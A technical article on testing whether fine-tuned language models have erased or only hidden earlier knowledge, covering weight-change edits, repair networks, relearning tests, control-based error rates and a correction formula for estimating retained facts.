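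The recovery comes from normalization. Because every hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part. At first this helps the new facts, whose individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned those facts, the individual parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in their way. If $s$ is the distance that the average old hidden state has moved, then approximately

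$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

$d$ is the number of values in a hidden state, and $\sigma$ is the size of a new fact's individual part. The margins $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measure how much the shared and individual parts, respectively, favour the right answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts.

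Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign of the bracketed expression determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. Early on, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, and both make the shift grow. After the predictions move to the correct half, the shared direction can't improve them further and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ stays near zero. When $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive, the shift starts to shrink. Without normalization, the equation is only $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never came back.

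The recovery is incomplete because training reverses the shift less strongly as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because the second matrix keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each old fact also drifts in its own way, because its individual part overlaps slightly with those of the new facts. This drift causes the erosion, and nothing reverses it. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

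Erosion limits how much dealing with the shift can help. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction at every training step, there was no collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Repeating 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 during training from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Erosion also limits what a relearning test can recover.

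### Subtracting the shift from the scores

If a common shift causes the collapse, cancelling it should let the model recall the old facts again. Palit and colleagues tested this in the small transformer without changing its weights. For each old fact, they recorded how much the score for each possible token had changed since the new training began. They averaged these changes over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, such as hometown, and subtracted the average from the scores.

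The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point was 99% instead of 53%. Keeping only the average change and discarding the part specific to each fact produced a shallower collapse and recovery.

This correction can't contain the individual answers, because it is the same for everyone in the group. At most, it can restore the information that group A's answers come from the first half. Each half contains at least 63 possible answers, so a model with only that information would rarely answer correctly. The information about who came from Boston must therefore have come from the new model.

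Few teams could use the method in its current form, because it requires a group of old facts that people ask about in the same way and at the same position in the text, and real questions vary. Palit and colleagues therefore looked for the shift in the weights.

### Removing one direction from each weight change

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size. Suppose that further training changed a tiny weight matrix by

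$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If one fact has the input (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the change moves their outputs by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first piece moves both outputs by (3, 0), and the second moves them by 1 in opposite directions. The squared entries of the whole change add up to 20, and the first piece accounts for 18 of that, so it is the top singular component. Removing it cancels the shift the two facts share and leaves what is specific to each.

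Any such piece moves the output along a single line, and the input determines only how far and in which direction. One piece therefore has little room for hundreds of separate answers, although the pieces removed from many matrices could together contain more.

Palit and colleagues applied this edit to OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They removed the top piece of the change from each of 112 weight matrices, seven in each of 16 layers. In a typical matrix, this piece made up about 15% of the squared size of the change. As a control, they instead removed a random piece of equal size. They measured recall on 422 facts from a public collection called CounterFact, on which the model scored 87% before the new training.

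The experiments used two kinds of new facts, in separate training runs. The arbitrary facts gave 250 invented people randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The real facts paired existing products with their manufacturers, and the model hadn't known these pairings. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to any question used to test old facts.

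| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | After removing the top piece | After removing a random piece | New facts recalled | After removing the top piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Arbitrary | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the missing old facts without using any old facts to decide what to remove. It also returned the model's predictions of ordinary text to nearly their earlier quality. But the model lost many of the new facts, so the edit is more useful as a test than as a remedy.

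The 88% after 80 steps is slightly above the starting score because the new training also taught the model to put an answer straight after the relation, as the training documents always did. In the first 30 steps, before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose to about 93%. For every fact it newly got right, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence with something that wasn't an answer.

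### Is the edit just rewinding the training?

Because the edit removes new facts as well as restoring old ones, it might have the same effect as going back to an earlier checkpoint. Palit and colleagues tested this by comparing the edited model with the unedited model at the point in training when it had learned the same share of the new facts. With the real facts, when both models knew 21% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 81%. When both knew 34% of the new facts, the figures were 88% and 73%, and at 66% they were 79% and 72%. No checkpoint in the training run did as well as the edited model on both old and new facts.

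The comparison also shows how much of the gain could come from returning the model to an earlier point in training. At step 400, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 55% to 79%. Earlier in training, when the model knew as many new facts as the edited model, it recalled 72% of the old ones. Only 7 of the 24 points gained therefore exceed what an earlier checkpoint could have given. The other 17 may also reflect facts that were hidden rather than erased, but this comparison can't establish that.

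The random control is weak because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the directions the model uses, so removing it would probably change very little. Removing the second-largest piece, or shrinking the whole change evenly, would be a stronger control. Multiplying every change by 0.92 removes the same 15% of its squared size without singling out a direction. If that restored as many old facts as removing the top direction, the top direction wouldn't be special.

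A negative result needs just as much care, because the top piece contains the common shift for only part of the training. At the bottom of the collapse, the effect of the edit was closely aligned with the shift in both small transformers (cosines of 0.75 and 0.97). After 1,200 steps, the cosines had fallen to 0.22 and 0.49, and the edit raised recall only from 29% to 37% in one transformer and from 73% to 88% in the other. If removing the top piece late in a run does nothing, the facts may be gone, or the shift may have spread over several pieces. Testing saved checkpoints can help distinguish these cases.

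### When the model doesn't recover by itself

With the arbitrary facts, OLMo's recall of old facts fell and then recovered slightly, but by step 400 it was only ten points above its level at step 80. Further training on the new facts therefore does not reliably restore recall of the old ones. With the real facts, recall never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

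Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to whether the name helps predict the answer. An invented person's employer can't be guessed from their name, so once the model favours the right group of answers, it must learn each fact separately, and the shift starts to get in the way. A product's maker can be partly guessed, since a car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction continues to help and training never removes it. If this is right, the regularities that help a model learn new material quickly may also keep its old knowledge hidden. Most material that companies train on has such regularities.

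Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model. They chose new answers that the tested old facts never use. In the associative memory, recall of old facts whose answers were in the same half as the new ones got steadily worse, and removing the shift hardly helped. If a company teaches its model about new employees in the same cities as the old ones, this edit probably won't restore much of what the model lost.

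In an earlier study, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tried a related edit on models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They decomposed the fine-tuned weights themselves and looked for large singular directions unlike any in the original weights, which they call intruder dimensions. Shrinking these directions made the model much better at predicting its original kind of text, with little loss on the new task. Models trained by updating all the weights had almost no intruder dimensions among their ten largest directions, so the edit suits LoRA models best. The result is evidence that a few directions can cause much of the damage, at least to text prediction.

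Simpler corrections recover little in released models. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, compared 14 pairs of old and new models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much worse the new ones had become at predicting web text. He fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for each of about 4,000 common tokens, added to that token's score whatever the prompt. He fitted the same kind of correction to the old model and counted only the new model's extra benefit. This correction recovered less than 10% of the decline in every pair. Adjusting the temperature as well recovered up to 36% in models with instruction or preference training, but only about 1% in models with further training on mathematics.

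These results don't rule out a common shift. Palit and colleagues subtracted a different average for each kind of question, while Yang used one correction for all text. A successful correction doesn't show what caused the damage. In a simulation, Yang damaged a small artificial model by adding random noise to its output weights, with no common bias or change of temperature, and the combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss.

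### Adding a repair instead of removing a change

It is also possible to leave all the new weights alone and add something that corrects their output. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small side network to a fine-tuned model. It reads the model's hidden states at six layers and computes a correction to the last one:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}.$$

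The gate $\lambda(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt $x$. It should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for questions from the field the model was fine-tuned for, so that the model keeps its new skill.

Tang and colleagues first trained a side network for each of several fine-tuned models, using general questions with their answers. They then trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce such side networks. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the damaged model, the average difference between that model's hidden states and the original model's on 150 general prompts. For a model fine-tuned in a new field, the hypernetwork can generate a repair in under a minute, without further training or any examples from that field.

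They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA in 12 fields. In the main test, three fields were new to the hypernetwork: classifying contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions about a text. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores in their own fields. By the published scores, the fine-tuned models had about 82% of the original average on those benchmarks before repair, so the repair closed a little over 60% of the gap.

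This is an impressive practical repair, but it is mixed evidence that the model had kept its abilities. The side networks and the hypernetwork were trained on labeled examples of the same kinds of tasks as the benchmarks, so this training may have taught some of the abilities again. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the original Qwen scored 51.4%, the version fine-tuned on questions about a text scored 59.9%, and the repaired version scored 70.4%. Fine-tuning had not lowered the score, and the original never reached 70% under this prompt, so the repair can't have simply restored an earlier score. Such gains also raise the average, offsetting losses on other benchmarks that the repair left in place.

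Other results are hard to explain unless the model retained its earlier abilities. After fine-tuning on voice-assistant requests, Qwen solved none of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. With the repair it solved 35.8%, close to the 39.3% it solved before fine-tuning. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% of the main model's, so it is unlikely to have learned to solve competition problems by itself. More likely, it stopped the main model from treating every prompt as a request to classify, and the main model did most of the mathematics.

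A repair that recovers little can wrongly suggest that a model has lost most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning on US Supreme Court cases lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.8% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. The repair raised the score only to 37.9% when the hypernetwork had not trained on this model, but to 62.8% in another run where it had. Both runs used the same general training questions, so the first repair had missed much of what the model could still do. For Llama after the contract training, though, MMLU rose only from 28.1% to 28.4%, and no higher than 32.8% when the hypernetwork had trained on that model. Llama may have lost the knowledge, or this kind of correction may be unable to recover it.

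Much of the repair is also the same for every model. When Tang and colleagues gave all the fine-tuned Qwen models one shared side network, the average general score fell by only 2.24 points, leaving more than two thirds of the improvement. The shared network may have learned a general lesson in how to answer benchmark questions, or it may correct damage that all the models share. Training a side network for the original model on the same questions would be a direct way to separate these explanations. If that model's ARC-Challenge score also rose to about 70%, the extra points would come from the new training and not from anything the fine-tuned model had kept.

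## Checking the tests themselves and reaching a verdict

A team can misread any of these tests. A repair that raises a science score may have restored the model's old knowledge or taught it the material again, and a relearning test that recovers nothing may have used the wrong learning rate. To find out how often a test gives a wrong result, the team has to run it on controls, which are cases where the team already knows whether the model stores the fact.

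A test's sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it recovers a stored fact. If a relearning test recovers 90 of 100 facts that the team deliberately hid in the model, $s$ is about 90%. The false recovery rate $f$ is the probability that the test produces the right answer when the fact isn't stored. If the same test produces 10 right answers to 100 questions whose answers the model never learned, $f$ is about 10%.

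### Facts the model never learned

Invented facts are the cleanest controls for false recoveries, because no training text can have contained them. Real facts can also serve as controls if they concern events later than anything in either model's training data. A team can also use questions that the old model failed in each of fifty attempts, but its weights may still store some of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, for example, could pick out answers that the model never wrote. Counting such stored facts as "never learned" makes the measured $f$ too high.

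Even invented facts can be partly guessable. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors to test Phi-1.5, a small model released before those authors were invented. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose markedly, which they attributed to accidental regularities in the questions. The model may also have been learning to answer with a letter. Because there are ten questions per author, some of the gain could have come from training on questions about the same person, if the split allowed that. A relearning test on such questions would appear to show retained knowledge in a model that never had any.

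Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examined a search program that builds a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. In earlier research, such a string had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on some 1,300 four-option biology questions. They calculate that the string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to hold the answers the model got right, which would take about 1,430. But the search had used fewer than ten of the questions and had no obvious way to get the answers to the rest.

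Feng and colleagues' direct experiment is more worrying. They overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions, used seven of those questions to build a string for that copy, and then gave the string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They think this suggests that a prompt can inject knowledge, though the string might also have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, a team that searches for prompts should run the same search on facts the model never learned. Feng and colleagues also want testers to disclose an "injection budget", a measure of how much information the test could have put into the model.

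### Facts the model stores but no longer gives

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the team needs facts that are certainly in the weights but that the model gets wrong. The best example so far is the set of birthdays that Deeb and Roger hid in a model by training only its later layers. Retraining recovered 48 of the 63 points of accuracy lost when the birthdays were hidden, which suggests that their relearning test has a sensitivity of about 76% on those facts. A team can copy the design with invented facts.

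Training a model from scratch on synthetic data, as Zheng and colleagues did with biographies, gives even better control over what the model learned and when. But it requires a separate, usually much smaller model.

The team can estimate $s$ with less work by using the list of lost items. Suppose the model answers 80 of them wrong when asked plainly but right when the prompt contains worked examples. Those facts are stored, so the team can check how many of them the relearning test restores without the examples. They are probably the easiest facts to reach, which would make this estimate of $s$ too high for the rest.

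Rates from any of these controls may not hold for real knowledge, because a well-known fact appears in many wordings during pretraining, while an invented one appears in a few sentences during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's unlearning methods mostly erased fine-tuned birthdays more thoroughly than facts from pretraining. Retraining may also undo deliberate suppression more easily than accidental damage. The main danger for $f$ is that random birthdays are harder to guess than the real answers being tested. Using several kinds of control and reporting the range is safer than relying on one number.

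Controls also catch ordinary errors in data and code. Khan and colleagues found that MMBench, a set of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put about half of the questions the model was supposed to forget into the material it was supposed to keep. In a relearning test, duplicates like these would teach the model the answers it is being tested on. The researchers also deliberately added two realistic coding errors to their training program. Each time, the run finished normally, but the effect they were measuring disappeared. If a test misses facts that the team knows are stored, the team should check the code first.

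### Testing the tests on whole models

Unlearning researchers have built collections of models for checking tests. For *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on material that included facts about invented authors, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then measured how well each of 12 scores separated the two groups, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model trained without them. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

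A score that compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers reached 0.95, while ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference, reached only 0.79. ROUGE was lower partly because a model can match the wording of a sentence without knowing the fact in it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of check to models that handle images as well as text.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, added a test that moves hidden states between models. It needs a model that learned the facts, a reference model that never saw them, and the model under test. While the first model processes a fact, the researchers replace its hidden states at one layer with those of the reference model and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Call this fall $d_l^{\text{ref}}$ for layer $l$. Then they do the same with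 hidden states from the model under test, which gives $d_l^{\text{test}}$. The score for a fact is

$$\frac{\sum_l d_l^{\text{ref}}\,e_l}{\sum_l d_l^{\text{ref}}}, \qquad e_l = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{d_l^{\text{test}}}{d_l^{\text{ref}}},\,0\right),\,1\right),$$

where the sums include only layers at which $d_l^{\text{ref}}$ exceeds 0.05. If the reference states lower the log-probability by 2 at some layer and the tested model's states lower it by 0.5, the fact counts as 25% erased there.

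They checked this score on models that had never seen a known share of the facts. A 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen 10% of them scored 0.15, and one that had never seen half scored 0.50. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.10 and 0.46. The test also separated trained from untrained models with an AUC of 0.97. A measure of the general similarity between hidden states reached only 0.65, which is another reason not to rely on general similarity.

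High AUCs don't give a team the $s$ and $f$ it needs. Each score averages over hundreds of facts, so it can reliably separate two models even if it is often wrong about individual facts. The models that knew the facts had also learned them in the ordinary way, and nobody had hidden anything from them. Developers rarely have a reference model for pretrained knowledge.

### From recoveries to retained facts

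With estimates of a test's false-positive and false-negative rates, a team can correct its raw result. Epidemiologists make the same kind of correction when a screening test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and showed how to correct it.

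Let $\pi$ be the share of lost items that the model still stores. The test recovers stored items at the rate $s$ and the others at the rate $f$, so the share it recovers in total is

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Take an invented case. A team asks 1,000 open questions, and the new model loses 150 of the answers the old model gave. When a grader judges them by meaning, 40 of the new answers turn out to be right, which leaves 110. A relearning test recovers 60% of these, or 66 items. With a false recovery rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 90%, the share still stored is

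$$\frac{0.60-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 62.5\%,$$

or about 69 items. If the sensitivity is only 70%, the same 66 recoveries imply $0.50/0.60$, about 83%, or 92 items. A weaker test misses more, so the team has to assume that more facts are hiding among its failures.

| | Recovered (66 items) | Not recovered (44 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Still stored if $s$ is 90% | 62 | 7 |
| Still stored if $s$ is 70% | 64 | 28 |

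The test's sensitivity matters little for interpreting the items that were recovered, but a great deal for the 44 that stayed wrong. If the sensitivity is at the high end, most of those 44 are gone, and if it is at the low end, most are still stored. A team that can't narrow down the sensitivity should report that 69 to 92 of the 110 items are probably still stored and 18 to 41 probably aren't. Asking more questions won't narrow these ranges, because they come from uncertainty about the test's sensitivity.

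Sampling error comes on top. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers. In the notation used here, their approximate variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_f} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_s}}{(s-f)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of lost items, $m_f$ the number of never-learned controls and $m_s$ the number of hidden ones. With 100 of each control and a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% interval around 62.5% is about ±13 points, treating the 110 items as a sample of everything the model could have lost. With a sensitivity of 70%, the interval around 83% is about ±20 points, so it would include full retention.

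A team can also use the formula to decide which controls to collect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend running a small pilot, then collecting more controls of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In the example with 90% sensitivity, the best ratio is about five hidden facts to three never-learned ones.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator $s-f$ is known as Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. A test that recovers 50% of stored facts and 40% of unlearned ones isn't worth correcting, because one extra recovery per hundred items raises the estimate by ten points.

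Sometimes the formula gives a share below zero or above one. Ausvet, which offers an online calculator for this correction, treats such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Using too few controls can cause this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations was estimated from three cases, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative.

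The formula also cannot correct the result of a test that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that flagged no faults in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction returns zero or less whatever error rates one assumes. A relearning test that restores no lost items would also give zero, and the team could trust that result only if the test had restored hidden facts under the same settings.

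*Catching One in Five* also points out a mismatch in its own illustration. For sensitivity, it used the share of kinds of fault that the judge caught, but the formula needs the share of individual faulty turns that the judge caught. Using a rate measured on whole models to correct results for single facts is the same mistake.

The correction also assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for the controls and the lost items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it applies error rates from 164 pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under shifts between the controls and the test data. Under the derivation above, the controls may contain a different share of stored facts from the lost items, but the test must work equally well on both sets. If hidden birthdays are easier to restore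 than partly lost chemistry facts, the correction will not remove the error.

### Reaching a verdict

The table below applies to groups of items, since one model's losses usually have several causes. The team should first set aside the items whose apparent loss a better grader can explain, then look for lost access, and only then consider erasure.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
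| The new model loses no more items than the old one does between two of its own runs, and the upper limit on the loss is below the one set in advance | Intact | None. Save the results as the next baseline |
| The original answer is right when a grader judges its meaning | Expression failure | Fix the grader, ask for short answers or show the wanted format |
| Another prompt, more attempts, retraining on other facts or a probe recovers clearly more lost items than never-learned ones | Access failure | Use the prompt that works. If none does, retrain on some of the old material |
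| No test does better on lost items than on never-learned facts, although the same tests recover most hidden facts | Probable erasure | Train on the missing material, return to the old weights or supply the facts in the prompt |
| The tests miss many hidden facts, recover many never-learned ones, or have too few controls | Undetermined | Improve the tests, keep the old weights and treat the answers as unavailable to users |

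Only the hidden controls let a team distinguish probable erasure from an undetermined result. Without them, a team that tries every method and recovers nothing can't tell why the methods failed.

Yong and colleagues allow for an "inconclusive" verdict when they compare image classifiers. They repeatedly resample their ten retrained networks to estimate the normal range of similarity, then check how often the network being tested falls outside it. If it does so at least 95% of the time, they report that it differs from the retrained networks. If it does so 5% of the time or less, they report no sign of a difference, though this doesn't prove that forgetting is complete. Anything in between is inconclusive. A team can do something similar by setting two cutoffs for the corrected share, say 20% and 80%, and calling a group mixed if its interval lies between them and undetermined if its interval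 crosses one.

In the invented example, the verdict is 40 expression failures, 69 to 92 items to which the model has lost access, and 18 to 41 probable erasures. The team should first fix the grading or the answer format to address the expression failures, then retrain on some of the old questions to restore access, and see what is still missing before paying for new training data.

A usable claim states how the knowledge was elicited and how much data and training that took. For the middle group, it might read: "We retrained copies of the new model on 88 of the lost items at a time, for six passes at each of six learning rates, and tested them on the remaining 22. The copies answered 60% correctly in one plain sentence. The same procedure recovered 10 of 100 facts the model had never learned and 90 of 100 that we had hidden." Other people can repeat that test, and they can accept its result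 even if they disagree with the corrected figure.

A claim of probable erasure has to list the recovery attempts that failed, for example: "Four prompts, 64 attempts per question and this retraining each recovered no more of these facts than of facts the model had never learned." That sentence stays true if somebody later finds a fifth prompt that works, whereas "The model has forgotten these facts" would not. If the only evidence for an access failure comes from a probe, the claim should say that a probe can read the answers but nobody has yet got the model to give them.

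### When the tests disagree

Suppose a relearning test with the rates above recovers a fact, but a probe with a sensitivity of 60% and a false recovery rate of 20% doesn't find it. The recovery multiplies the odds that the fact is stored by $0.90/0.10 = 9$, and the probe's failure multiplies them by $0.40/0.80 = 0.5$. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 4.5, so the team should lean towards concluding that the fact is stored, as it usually should when a good test succeeds and a mediocre one fails.

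This multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the right option were easy to spot, a model would pass both a multiple-choice test and a relearning test scored on the same four options, so agreement between them provides little more evidence than one result. Combining tests with different weaknesses, such as a written answer and a probe trained on other facts, gives stronger evidence.

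Some test results disagree because the tests measure different things. Feng and colleagues found that relearning brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy when they scored the most likely answer letter, but not when they scored the most likely answer text. Their optimised string produced a similar gap, with 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A team with results like these should report both and base its verdict on the format its users need.

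Outputs and hidden states can also move in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still did well on the material they were meant to keep. Compared with the original model, 132 were closer to a retrained reference in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in their hidden states. Both findings can be right, since a model may compute similar answers in a different way. A company whose customers need answers should judge these models by their outputs, but one that must keep a secret from attackers who hold the weights also needs to check the hidden states.

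Researchers don't agree on a ranking of the tests either. The score that compares right and wrong answers came third of 12 in Dorna and colleagues' overall ranking and sixteenth of 20 in Lee, Kim and Jo's. It separated models with and without the facts equally well in both papers. The rankings differed because of the score's stability after compression and relearning, which the two papers calculate differently. A team that uses the top test from a published ranking therefore still needs to run its own controls.

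### What each level of access allows

A tester who can use a model only through an interface can compare saved answers, grade them by meaning, change the prompt, offer candidate answers and sample many attempts. The tester can get $f$ for each method from invented facts. These methods can establish an expression failure, or an access failure that a prompt can fix. If every prompt fails, the verdict is nearly always undetermined, because the tester cannot distinguish a deeply hidden fact from an erased one. The provider may also have changed its hidden instructions or decoding settings, so an apparent loss may not come from training.

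Customers of a fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of a model on examples they upload, can also run the relearning test. A few examples may be enough. Feng and colleagues cite an unlearned model whose accuracy on biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples of other material, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Customers can also teach the model invented facts, train it to withhold them and see whether the test recovers them. But the service may fix the learning rate or train only a small set of added weights, so a failure to recover knowledge under one setting is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

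With the weights of both the old and new models, a team can run every test: probes, edits to the weight change, and transfers of hidden states from the new model into the old one. It can also build hidden controls in chosen layers and try many learning rates. A team needs this level of access to realistically reach a verdict of probable erasure, and is in a much weaker position with only the new model's weights.

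### When to test

A single test at the end of training can mislead, because recall of old facts may collapse, partly return and then erode within one run. Testing at fixed step counts can miss the low point. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, recall took up to three times as many steps to reach its low point, but the model's accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same. With fewer new facts, the low point came at a later stage of learning them. A sensible schedule would therefore include a short test when the model reaches, for example, 5%, 25%, 50% and 90% accuracy on the new task, and another at the end of training.

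These interim tests can be small, since a few hundred baseline items with their margins will show whether recall is falling, flat or returning. The team should run the full set of tests on the model it intends to use and, if that model has lost something, on the checkpoint with the lowest recall. If the relearning test recovers nearly everything at that checkpoint but much less at the end of training, some facts have eroded between the two, and an earlier checkpoint may be the better model. The team should report that earlier checkpoint's losses on items that weren't used to select it.

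A dip in the middle of a run is no reason to stop, but waiting is risky because the model doesn't always recover. Palit and colleagues found that larger learning rates made the collapse deeper in their small transformers.

Every later stage of training needs its own check. Thede and colleagues found that preference training can bring back part of what fine-tuning suppressed. It can also hide knowledge that was still accessible. Lost access is best restored before the next stage, because further training can erode facts the model no longer uses, and the loss may then be beyond repair. Compression needs a check too, since Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding a model's weights to four bits reversed a verdict of successful unlearning.

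Teams should compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the first model in the series. If a team accepts a loss of 2% of the remaining knowledge at every stage, the model will have lost $1 - 0.98^5$, or almost 10%, of the original knowledge after five stages, even though every check passed.
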